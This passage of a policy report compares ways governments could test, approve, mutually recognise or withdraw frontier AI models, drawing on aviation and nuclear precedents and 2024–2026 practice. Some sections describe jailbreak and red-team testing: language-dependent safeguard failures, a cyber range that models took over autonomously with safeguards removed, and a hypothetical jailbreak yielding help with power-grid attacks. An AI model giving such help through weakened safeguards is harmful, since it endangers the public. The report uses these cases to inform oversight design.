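| World Internet Conference | Common standards | Domestic regulation, with mutual recognition of standards | Conventions, introduced gradually | ICAO, Convention on Nuclear Safety, World Health Organization |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Its own models | Smaller training runs elsewhere | Bans on large training runs, chip controls | CERN |
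| Forethought | Its own models, by a vote of governments | No separate approval of the project's models | No AI trade with countries that keep training frontier models | Intelsat |

### AI has no complete specification

Under DO-178C, the standard that aircraft software must meet, developers of the most critical software must link every requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains why a trained model cannot pass such a check. No engineer wrote its weights to satisfy particular requirements, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Zietsman quotes an aviation study that describes the link between requirements and behaviour as "statistical rather than deterministic".

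Aviation bodies are working on a standard for AI in aircraft, planned for December 2026. It would require tracing the training data and the model instead of lines of code, and would set statistical limits on performance.

Zietsman proposes applying the old discipline to the documents that govern an AI system, such as the instructions a company gives its model. Each document should include a definition of success, a way to verify it and an expiry date. For example, a bank that gave its customer-service model access to new records would have to check whether the old instructions were still adequate. Aviation has a similar rule for software tools. When a tool's environment changes, the company must show that the new environment is equivalent or have the tool approved again.

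That rule would be useful for AI updates, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a complete set of instructions does not show that a model follows them. Zietsman also reports that 37 per cent of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold. The threshold comes from Zietsman's own framework, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of the systems are unsafe.

The objection is most damaging to plans that copy aviation's validation of type certificates. Validation depends on an exact certification basis that two authorities can read the same way. If an AI standard required only that a model not give dangerous help to terrorists, one regulator's finding of compliance might mean little to another. Still, aviation has never relied on specifications alone, and also uses flight tests and limits on the probability of failure.

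Nuclear licensing fits AI somewhat better. The applicant uses evidence to argue that its plant is safe, and the regulator judges the argument as a whole. Belfield suggests asking AI developers for a similar "safety case" before large training runs. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core heats up when a pump fails, but nobody can yet calculate how a new model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Arguments that rest so heavily on judgment are also harder for a second regulator to reuse, as the separate reviews of reactor designs have shown.

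### International bodies took decades to develop

Governments approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956 and founded the agency in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies. But the standard agreement for its full inspections came only in the early 1970s, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety did not take effect until ten years after Chernobyl.

The objection about delay also applies to aviation, since ICAO started its audits more than fifty years after the Chicago Convention. The objection about needing a disaster applies mainly to nuclear safety, because the Chicago Convention was not a response to a single disaster.

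RSIS replies that AI regulation need not take as long, since governments can learn from the IAEA. Trager and two co-authors argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start and use trade to draw in the rest. These are good reasons to expect a faster start, but the voluntary outcomes of the first AI summits suggest that the main obstacle was not a lack of knowledge about how to build an institution. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. Forethought wants detailed plans ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion, which comes close to saying that a disaster may have to happen first.

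Even an existing organisation might work too slowly. In 2023, Trager et al. and Hausenloy et al. each suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for strict rules. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March that year, at twenty times that amount, and reports that by September 2024 governments were mostly using a threshold of 10²⁶.

The proposals differ on whether the computation threshold should rise or fall. Belfield would raise it so that the rules cover only the largest models, while Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it as companies learn to do more with less computation. An international committee would have to settle this question repeatedly, and the IAEA takes about three years to issue one safety requirement.

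### Governments may refuse foreign inspectors

A frontier model's weights and training methods are valuable to rival companies and armies. Ho and colleagues warn that inspections could reveal state secrets to an adversary. Such fears have precedents. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American drug industry, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

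The usual reply is that inspectors can learn what they need without seeing the model. For example, they could check a few randomly chosen chips for tampering, or measure remotely whether a data centre is busy. Belfield makes the same point to critics who say software is too intangible for an IAEA-style agency, arguing that training a model takes enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity, even though the trained model may be only a file.

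This reply is good for a treaty that limits training but much weaker for approving a model's release, because counting chips shows how large a training run was, not whether the resulting model is safe. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that even inspectors with good access to data centres would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to plans based on safeguards. Nuclear safety reviews avoid it because they take place only at a country's invitation, and aviation authorities already let foreign specialists read design documents and fly new aircraft. The IAIO would avoid it by auditing regulators instead of models, but importing countries might then miss a dangerous feature, as EASA did with the 737 MAX. A government that wants to protect its citizens from a foreign model needs testers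 it trusts to examine that model, even if they never take the weights back to their own country.

### Will common standards be too weak?

If an organisation needs broad agreement, its most reluctant members can keep its standards low. Both precedents support this concern, since ICAO's airworthiness standards are only broad minimums and the 2015 attempt to set binding requirements for older nuclear plants failed.

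A low minimum standard does less harm if countries may set stricter ones. Trager and colleagues envisage one set of standards for the world and perhaps stricter ones among allies, who would find it easier to share secrets. They point out that many countries already add their own safety requirements to ICAO's. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner from there crashed in Sinai, and it did not need ICAO's agreement to do so. The EU also adopted stricter rules for nuclear plants than the rest of the world would accept.

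The effect of a common standard depends largely on whether a country that accepts it may still refuse a product that meets it. Trager and colleagues describe an arrangement for electrical equipment in which countries may not repeat tests that a recognised body has already done. This saves companies money and stops governments from using tests to protect local industry. If AI regulators accepted the same rule, a model would have to pass only the common test, even if that test was weak.

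A single multinational developer would make the problem worse. Countries with stricter standards could not turn to a safer competitor, because that developer would be the only source of the most advanced models. Their regulators would have to accept the version the other members had voted for or go without those models.

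## 2024 to 2026: who can test or block an AI model today

No international body can approve or block an AI model. The European Union and China have laws that give them powers over frontier models. The United States mostly tests models by agreement with their developers, but in June 2026 it used export law to take two models off the market. Government institutes in several countries have tested models together, so far mainly to improve their testing methods.

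### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models for all 27 member states, through its AI Office. Companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. The AI Office is the nearest AI equivalent of EASA, but it does not certify models, and companies may release them without its permission.

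The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

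Most of the evidence therefore comes from the developer. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the code encourages companies that publish their weights to concentrate on safeguards before release, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. Signatories also promise to send the AI Office a risk report before releasing a model. Meta declined to sign, though the Act's duties still apply to it.

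The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's release or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission would mostly use these powers after a release, when it could no longer retrieve any published weights.

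Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build with a model, such as software for screening job applicants. If an authority finds a product dangerous and the company does not correct it, the authority can ban the product from its own market. It must then tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the product too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides, and the member state must lift the ban if the Commission rejects it.

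This procedure covers products, not the models they run on, but a country can sometimes achieve the same result through another law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it considered the company's answers about privacy insufficient, and it did not have to judge whether the model was safe.

### China

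China comes closest to approving AI before release, although it regulates services offered to the public rather than the models themselves. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this condition broadly. In practice the company must complete the filing before launch, so the filing works much like a licence.

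A 2024 technical document, which a national standard has since replaced, describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of which concern content, such as material that undermines state power or discriminates against a group. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer.

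These figures are unusually exact for an AI standard. Another country's regulator could run the same test, but only if it shared the CAC's view of which answers are acceptable. It would also learn little about some of the dangers that worry governments most. Özcan and colleagues point out that the Chinese rules apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

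By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since.

A company that builds a public service on someone else's model must choose one that has completed the filing, which makes it difficult to use a foreign model in China. Apple, for example, turned to the Chinese company Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold there. The CAC can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, so they would not stop a dangerous model from operating inside the company that built it.

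### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

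The agreements lead to voluntary improvements but not to a decision on release. The government became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created classified National Security Agency tests of models' cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The results help officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

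The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argued that existing national security laws gave the government no obvious way to make a company submit its model. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and barred foreigners from using them. This essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

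Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company told Fortune (2026) that customers first had to get clearance from the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a full launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

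The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require public reasons and court review. The official was right that no statute required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen a rival lose its market and had a strong reason to agree. The government therefore probably had much of a licensing authority's power without the usual duties.

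The export controls also affected countries that had no part in the decision. Unlike in aviation, the exporting government kept a product from foreign users regardless of their own regulators' views.

Other governments would also find it hard to rely on the American reviews. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models, and that only the companies that may take part will know the details. A foreign regulator cannot compare an American finding with its own requirements if it does not know what standard the model had to meet.

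Some of the checking may soon pass to private firms. On 3 December the government's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, so a foreign regulator would want to know who can dismiss them and who sees their findings.

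### Who performs each task now

The table applies the six approval tasks to the law and practice of December 2026.

| Task | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Binding duties, with a voluntary code for the details | Binding measures and a national standard | Classified tests and an unpublished voluntary framework |
| Gathering evidence | The developer; the AI Office can run its own tests | The company offering the service | The developer; CAISI tests by agreement |
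| Making the finding of compliance | The AI Office, usually after release | The CAC, before public launch | Nobody, because federal law sets no safety standard for models |
| Permitting use | No permission needed to release a model | Completed filing needed for most public services | No permission needed in law, though officials have cleared some releases |
| Watching for defects | Developers must report serious incidents | Companies must correct and report illegal content | CAISI tests some released models by agreement |
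| Withdrawing permission | The Commission can order a model off the market | Regulators can suspend a service | Export controls can cut off foreign users |

Some American states have their own rules. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. The frameworks make companies' promises public, but each company writes its own, so two models can comply while meeting quite different standards.

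Most other governments would struggle with the technical tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had made reasonable progress in setting up institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment counts visible arrangements and does not measure how well they work, so actual capacity could be lower.

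### The three bills in Congress

In December 2026, Congress was considering three proposals to create a US regulator for frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

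| Proposal | Approval before release? | Who tests the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No, and it sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence, but models must meet government standards and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

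Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act (*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

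Hashim and colleagues think Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current practice into a formal licensing system. The Act would also give other governments an American approval with legal meaning, which they now lack. But private organisations would verify the models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. A foreign regulator would therefore have to trust those organisations as well as the Commerce Department, much as EASA depends on Boeing employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf.

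The SAFE AI Act relies more on the government's own testers, who would examine models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and could require people to oversee AI research done by AI systems. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

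The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to meet most requirements until July 2028. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, and the bill had only one Republican backer.

### What governments learned from testing together

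In November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own hacking challenges. The model solved 32.5 per cent of the American challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. It solved 36 per cent of the British apprentice-level challenges, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model.

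The two success rates look similar, but the institutes used different tasks. A government that saw only the American results might have thought the new model slightly weaker at hacking than its best rival, while the British results suggested the opposite. Neither institute had necessarily made a mistake. A third country would have needed the task lists as well as the scores to decide which result was relevant to it.

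The international network of government institutes began work that month, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as founding members. In a first pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text, and its abilities in several languages.

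Singapore led the second exercise, which the network describes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages:

- Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean
- English and French
- Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu

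The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied, so part of an apparent difference between two languages could come from the grading. The network concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture. A literal translation of a question about fraud, for instance, may describe a scam that nobody in the other country would attempt. The network also concluded that testers should try out the grader's instructions thoroughly beforehand and that human reviewers need clearer guidelines.

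A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants used both open and closed models but focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best. An agent's result can depend on which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how long it may work, so a regulator would need to know these settings before using another country's score.

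The exercises support sharing evidence more strongly than they support accepting another country's verdict. Kenya would learn little about a model's safeguards in Kiswahili from a test in French. A test of whether a model can design a cyberattack depends much less on the user's country, so Kenya could reasonably rely on it if the testers disclosed their method. The exercises did not test whether two institutes would reach the same decision about releasing a model, because the network does not make such decisions.

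### A British test that another regulator could use

The UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely practise attacks. Zero Energy imitated a well-protected company, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

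The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capabilities. A regulator elsewhere could use it as strong evidence that the models can do serious damage without their safeguards. Because the institute had switched the safeguards off, that regulator would have more reason to ask how well they work than to repeat the test. The simulated company also had no staff trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The regulator should ask for the records of the runs to see whether the error made much difference.

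Checking a sample would be cheap at $168 a run, and would resemble the way the FAA and EASA audit some of each other's approvals. A small country would find it harder to build a comparable network and to persuade OpenAI to supply a model without safeguards. Even the British institute depends on developers' cooperation. It also cannot block a model, so another government could rely on its findings but would have no British approval to recognise.

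### Accepting another country's approval

No government is known to have formally agreed to accept another's approval of a frontier model. Most issue no such approval, and China's approval covers only services offered to the public in China. EU countries share a supervisor for models, but they do so under a single EU law rather than by recognising each other's decisions.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets an assessment body outside the EU do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The EU has similar agreements with several countries for other products but apparently none yet for AI. Assessment bodies check certain high-risk AI products, such as some facial recognition systems. They do not approve general-purpose models, so an agreement under Article 39 would not make an American or Japanese test of a frontier model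 binding in Europe.

Companies can already obtain some certificates that are recognised abroad. A national accreditation body checks whether a laboratory or auditing firm is competent, and accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to treat each other's checks as equivalent. A Japanese customer can then have some confidence in a certificate from an accredited Dutch auditor, if the agreement covers that type of certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard of this kind, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company could meet it and still release a dangerous model. The accreditation agreements also do not oblige any government to let a product onto its market.

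*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies as unsure which of the many AI rules and standards to follow and which firms to hire to check their compliance. It proposes certification and assurance as a way to connect different countries' systems. Accreditation would help by showing which testers are competent, but governments would still have to agree on what the testers should look for and how much risk is acceptable.

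Neither the United States nor China has announced common tests or a plan to accept the other's approvals. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. In November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

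## Four ways to divide approval of one AI model

Suppose twenty governments set up an AI developer by treaty and put it outside the control of every national regulator. The developer finishes a frontier model, which it runs on its own servers in three member states. It wants to offer the model over the internet in all twenty and needs approval first. Six weeks after the launch, it has an update ready that adds further training on computer code and a tool for operating a user's computer. Kenya, one of the twenty, refuses the update because the extra training has weakened the model's safeguards in Kiswahili. Some months later, a researcher in Canada finds a way of wording requests that gets the model to help plan attacks on power grids.

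The governments could divide the work of approval in four ways:

- Validated certificate: an international body certifies the model, and each state validates the certificate after examining only the subjects on a published list.
- Binding certificate: the international body's certificate applies in all twenty states, which control only particular local uses.
- National licences: the international body writes standards, and twenty regulators share reviews but each decide for themselves.
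- Certified regulators: the international body certifies national regulators, and every state accepts the approvals of a certified one.

The case is invented, and nobody has tried any of these designs on a frontier model, so the descriptions of how each would work are inferred from aviation and nuclear practice.

### Which updates need a technical review

All four designs need a rule for deciding which updates regulators must examine again. In aviation, a change that meets any of ten criteria is classed as non-basic, which makes it open to technical review by foreign authorities. No aviation authority has applied these criteria to AI models, so the classifications in the table are inferences.

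| Change | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Non-basic | It is a new design, like a new type of aircraft |
| Further training of an approved model | Usually non-basic | It casts doubt on the assumptions behind earlier tests |
| New tool | Non-basic if the model can act in a new way; basic if regulators have approved a similar tool | It may be a novel use of existing technology |
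| New safeguard | Basic if the developer adds a familiar kind of filter and removes nothing; otherwise non-basic | Replacing a safeguard may change a special condition, or affect one that a state ordered |
| Faster service from the same model | Basic, and probably minor | The answers stay the same |

The further training and the computer tool each make the developer's update non-basic. Most recent commercial releases would fall in the same class. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better coding and computer use, which a regulator would want to test again.

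A developer could argue for a narrower reading, because familiar technology does not count as new, nor does a method of showing compliance that both the FAA and EASA have already used in a similar context. A slightly better model, built and tested the same way as its predecessor, might therefore be classified as basic.

This argument is riskier for AI than for aircraft, as the sudden jump in results between OpenAI's models in the British cyber-range tests shows. To manage this risk, regulators could run a short set of automated tests for dangerous abilities before classifying an update, and treat the update as basic if the results stayed within limits they had agreed in advance.

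Regulators could devote the resources they save to harder cases. The FAA and EASA have agreed to rely more on the certificating authority for lower-risk projects so they can concentrate on innovative and higher-risk ones.

Regulators would also have to decide what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In aviation, adding another version of an aircraft to an existing type certificate counts as basic if it meets none of the ten criteria. Removing a model's safeguards would hardly count as basic, so the international body could review the weights once but would need to issue two approvals with different conditions.

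Regulators also have to test the same version that users get. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped tasks too soon. OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). A regulator in the same position could approve one version while the developer released another.

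Aviation's procedure for prototype parts would help. Under the 2025 amendment between the FAA and EASA, a European manufacturer can send a part to the United States with a provisional form before the authority has approved the design data. The manufacturer must replace the form after approval and before the aircraft enters service. An AI developer could similarly give regulators a test copy marked as provisional. The final certificate would record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

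### A certificate that each state validates

With a validated certificate, the international body acts as the certificating authority. It sets the certification basis, tests the model and certifies it. Each state has already compared its rules with the international standard and published the significant differences.

The FAA and EASA call these significant standards differences. They list a difference only if meeting the importing authority's rule would require a change to the design or its manuals, more evidence of compliance, or limits on the product's operation. Each authority draws up its list for a particular pair of rule versions, without waiting for a company to apply. Twenty states would need twenty lists, because each would compare its rules with one international standard. Comparing every pair of states' rules directly would take 190 comparisons.

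Kenya's list includes safeguards in Kiswahili. For the first approval, its specialists test only these safeguards and rely on the international body for the rest. When the update arrives, they repeat their tests and find that the model now explains in Kiswahili how to commit a fraud that it refuses to explain in English. Kenya declines to validate the update, and the other nineteen states go ahead.

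The developer then has to improve the Kiswahili safeguards, keep the old version running for Kenya or withdraw from the country. If the old version stays, someone has to pay for its servers and correct its faults for as long as Kenya uses it.

Kenya would have been in a weaker position if it had not listed Kiswahili, because under the aviation procedures the international body should challenge any examination of an unlisted subject. An AI agreement should let a state add a subject during a review if the state has test results showing a problem.

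Later approvals could go faster. If the FAA and EASA have already applied a special condition in a similar context and expect no changes, the importing authority only handles the paperwork. An experienced manufacturer can get a shorter list of subjects for its own products if both authorities agree in writing. These shortcuts would suit a developer that releases a similar model every few months. But the member states own this model, so they should wait to use them until it has a good safety record.

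Canada's regulator learns of the power-grid flaw first. In aviation, a country where an aircraft is registered can question the manufacturer directly after telling the certificating authority about its investigation. If the two authorities consult each other and still disagree about the danger, their managers hold a teleconference before the importing authority acts alone. When a model can help someone attack a power grid, Canada should be able to block access before holding that call.

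If the international body withdraws its certificate, the governments also need to know whether the twenty national certificates remain valid. When EASA revokes the certificate of a European product, the FAA investigates and decides whether to do the same, but EASA revokes its own certificate when the FAA revokes that of an American product. Automatically suspending the national certificates would be safer for a hosted model, since the developer could restore service quickly if the withdrawal proved mistaken.

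### A certificate that binds every state

A binding certificate would work much like an EASA type certificate within the EU. The developer would apply once and could launch everywhere on the same day. Kenya could not refuse the update, though it could forbid banks and hospitals to use the model in Kiswahili.

This division is hard to maintain for general-purpose models. If Kenya also banned the model from schools, public offices and customer service, it would in effect have refused to approve it. The treaty could let a state restrict any specific use for which it has evidence of local harm, but not ordinary public access. Governments would still argue about borderline cases.

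A binding certificate allows the quickest response to the power-grid flaw, because one order to one developer covers all twenty states. But if the international body hesitates, Canada has to wait. China and EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, which they could not have done under a binding certificate like this one. Any state should therefore be able to suspend the model at home for a short period, perhaps 30 days. The suspension would then lapse unless the international body confirmed it.

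The body would also have to define a dangerous flaw in advance, as the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It had seen the method used to find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak.

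Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If this is right, a rule that suspended a model after any successful jailbreak would take every model off the market. A better rule would base suspension on whether the jailbreak gives people seriously harmful help that they could not already get elsewhere. The international body would test this itself. It could keep the jailbreak method secret from the public but should describe it to the developer and all twenty regulators.

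### Twenty national licences

If each state issues its own licence, the international body publishes the standard and organises a joint review, which the IAEA encourages among nuclear regulators. Kenya can refuse the update for any reason its law allows.

Belfield writes that if a model had not proved acceptably safe, a regulator might require its developer to run more tests, put more safeguards around the model, or train it further on different data. A developer could manage the first two demands from twenty regulators, because it can run extra tests for Kenya and add a filter for use there without changing the model's weights.

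Further training causes more trouble. If Kenya persuades the developer to train the model on more Kiswahili, the weights change for everyone, and the other nineteen regulators cannot be sure their findings still apply. The developer could avoid this by keeping a separate Kenyan model, but it would soon have several versions to maintain, as happened with the EPR reactor. The regulators should therefore agree to send demands for retraining to the joint review and let individual states set conditions only on safeguards, tools and permitted users.

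When the power-grid flaw appears, nobody can order the model off the market in all twenty states. Canada suspends its licence and warns the others, and each of them decides for itself what to do. The developer might voluntarily shut the model down everywhere. If it doesn't, an attacker can use the model in whichever state acts last.

### Certified regulators

The international body might instead judge only the regulators, rather than the model. This design takes jurisdictional certification from Trager and colleagues and adds a duty to accept approvals from certified regulators. The developer applies to one of these regulators, which becomes the lead regulator, and the other nineteen states accept its decision.

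A developer that could choose its lead regulator would be tempted to pick the quickest or most lenient one. The founding treaty should name the regulator in advance, or have several certified regulators appoint a joint team.

Kenya has promised to accept the lead regulator's approval of the update. To keep the update out, it must persuade that regulator to reopen its review or ask the international body to withdraw the regulator's certification. Withdrawing certification would cast doubt on every model the regulator had approved, which is far too drastic a response to a problem in one language. Kenya needs an exception that lets it refuse an individual model on stated safety grounds.

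Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond quickly to violations because they deal directly with companies in their own country. The lead regulator could act just as fast on the power-grid flaw, but only if the treaty gave it legal power over the international developer.

| | Validated certificate | Binding certificate | National licences | Certified regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
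| Writing the standard | International body; states list their differences | International body | International body; states turn it into national rules | International body sets the minimum for national rules |
| Gathering evidence | Developer and international body; states test listed subjects | Developer and international body | Developer, joint review team and national regulators | Developer and lead regulator |
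| Making the finding of compliance | International body; states on listed subjects | International body | Each national regulator | Lead regulator |
| Permitting use | Each state | International body; states for particular uses | Each state | Lead regulator, for all twenty states |
| Watching for defects | International body, with reports from states | International body, with reports from states | Developer and national regulators | Lead regulator, with reports from other states |
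| Withdrawing permission | International body everywhere; each state at home | International body | Each state at home | Lead regulator |
| Can one state stop deployment at home? | Yes | No, unless it has an emergency power | Yes | No, unless there is a safety exception |

### Work and delay

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what the designs would cost. Apart from the aviation time limits, all the inputs are invented:

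- A full review of a frontier model takes ten specialists 60 working days, or 600 specialist-days.
- Each national regulator has three specialists for frontier models.
- A state that validates a certificate repeats a tenth of the full review (60 specialist-days). A state that issues its own licence after a joint review repeats three-tenths (180).
- The international body spends 60 specialist-days a year checking each certified regulator, or 1,200 in all. Five releases a year share this cost, which comes to 240 each.

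The calculation takes its aviation time limits from the FAA and EASA: 30 working days to ask for missing information, 15 to approve a basic design change and 20 to issue a basic type certificate. Technical examinations have no time limit, so the calculation estimates their length from the number of specialists.

If the states start after the international or joint review has finished, a validated certificate takes 60 + 30 + 20 = 110 working days, and national licences take 60 + 30 + 60 = 150. The certificate's last 20 days are the time three specialists need to do 60 specialist-days of work. If the states instead do their work during the main review and then use the full 20 days to issue their approvals, both take 80 working days.

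| Design | Specialist-days for one model | Working days if states start afterwards | Working days if states work alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated certificate | 600 + 20 × 60 = 1,800 | 110 | 80 |
| Binding certificate | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| National licences with a joint review | 600 + 20 × 180 = 4,200 | 150 | 80 |
| Certified regulators | 600 + 240 = 840 | 60 | 60 |

Without sharing, the twenty regulators would need 12,000 specialist-days to review one model, and three specialists would take 200 working days to finish each country's review.

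Frontier developers release models faster than this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 60 and 49 working days, counting public holidays as working days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, 35 working days after GPT-5.4. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company introduced GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the two releases were between 34 and 55 working days apart.

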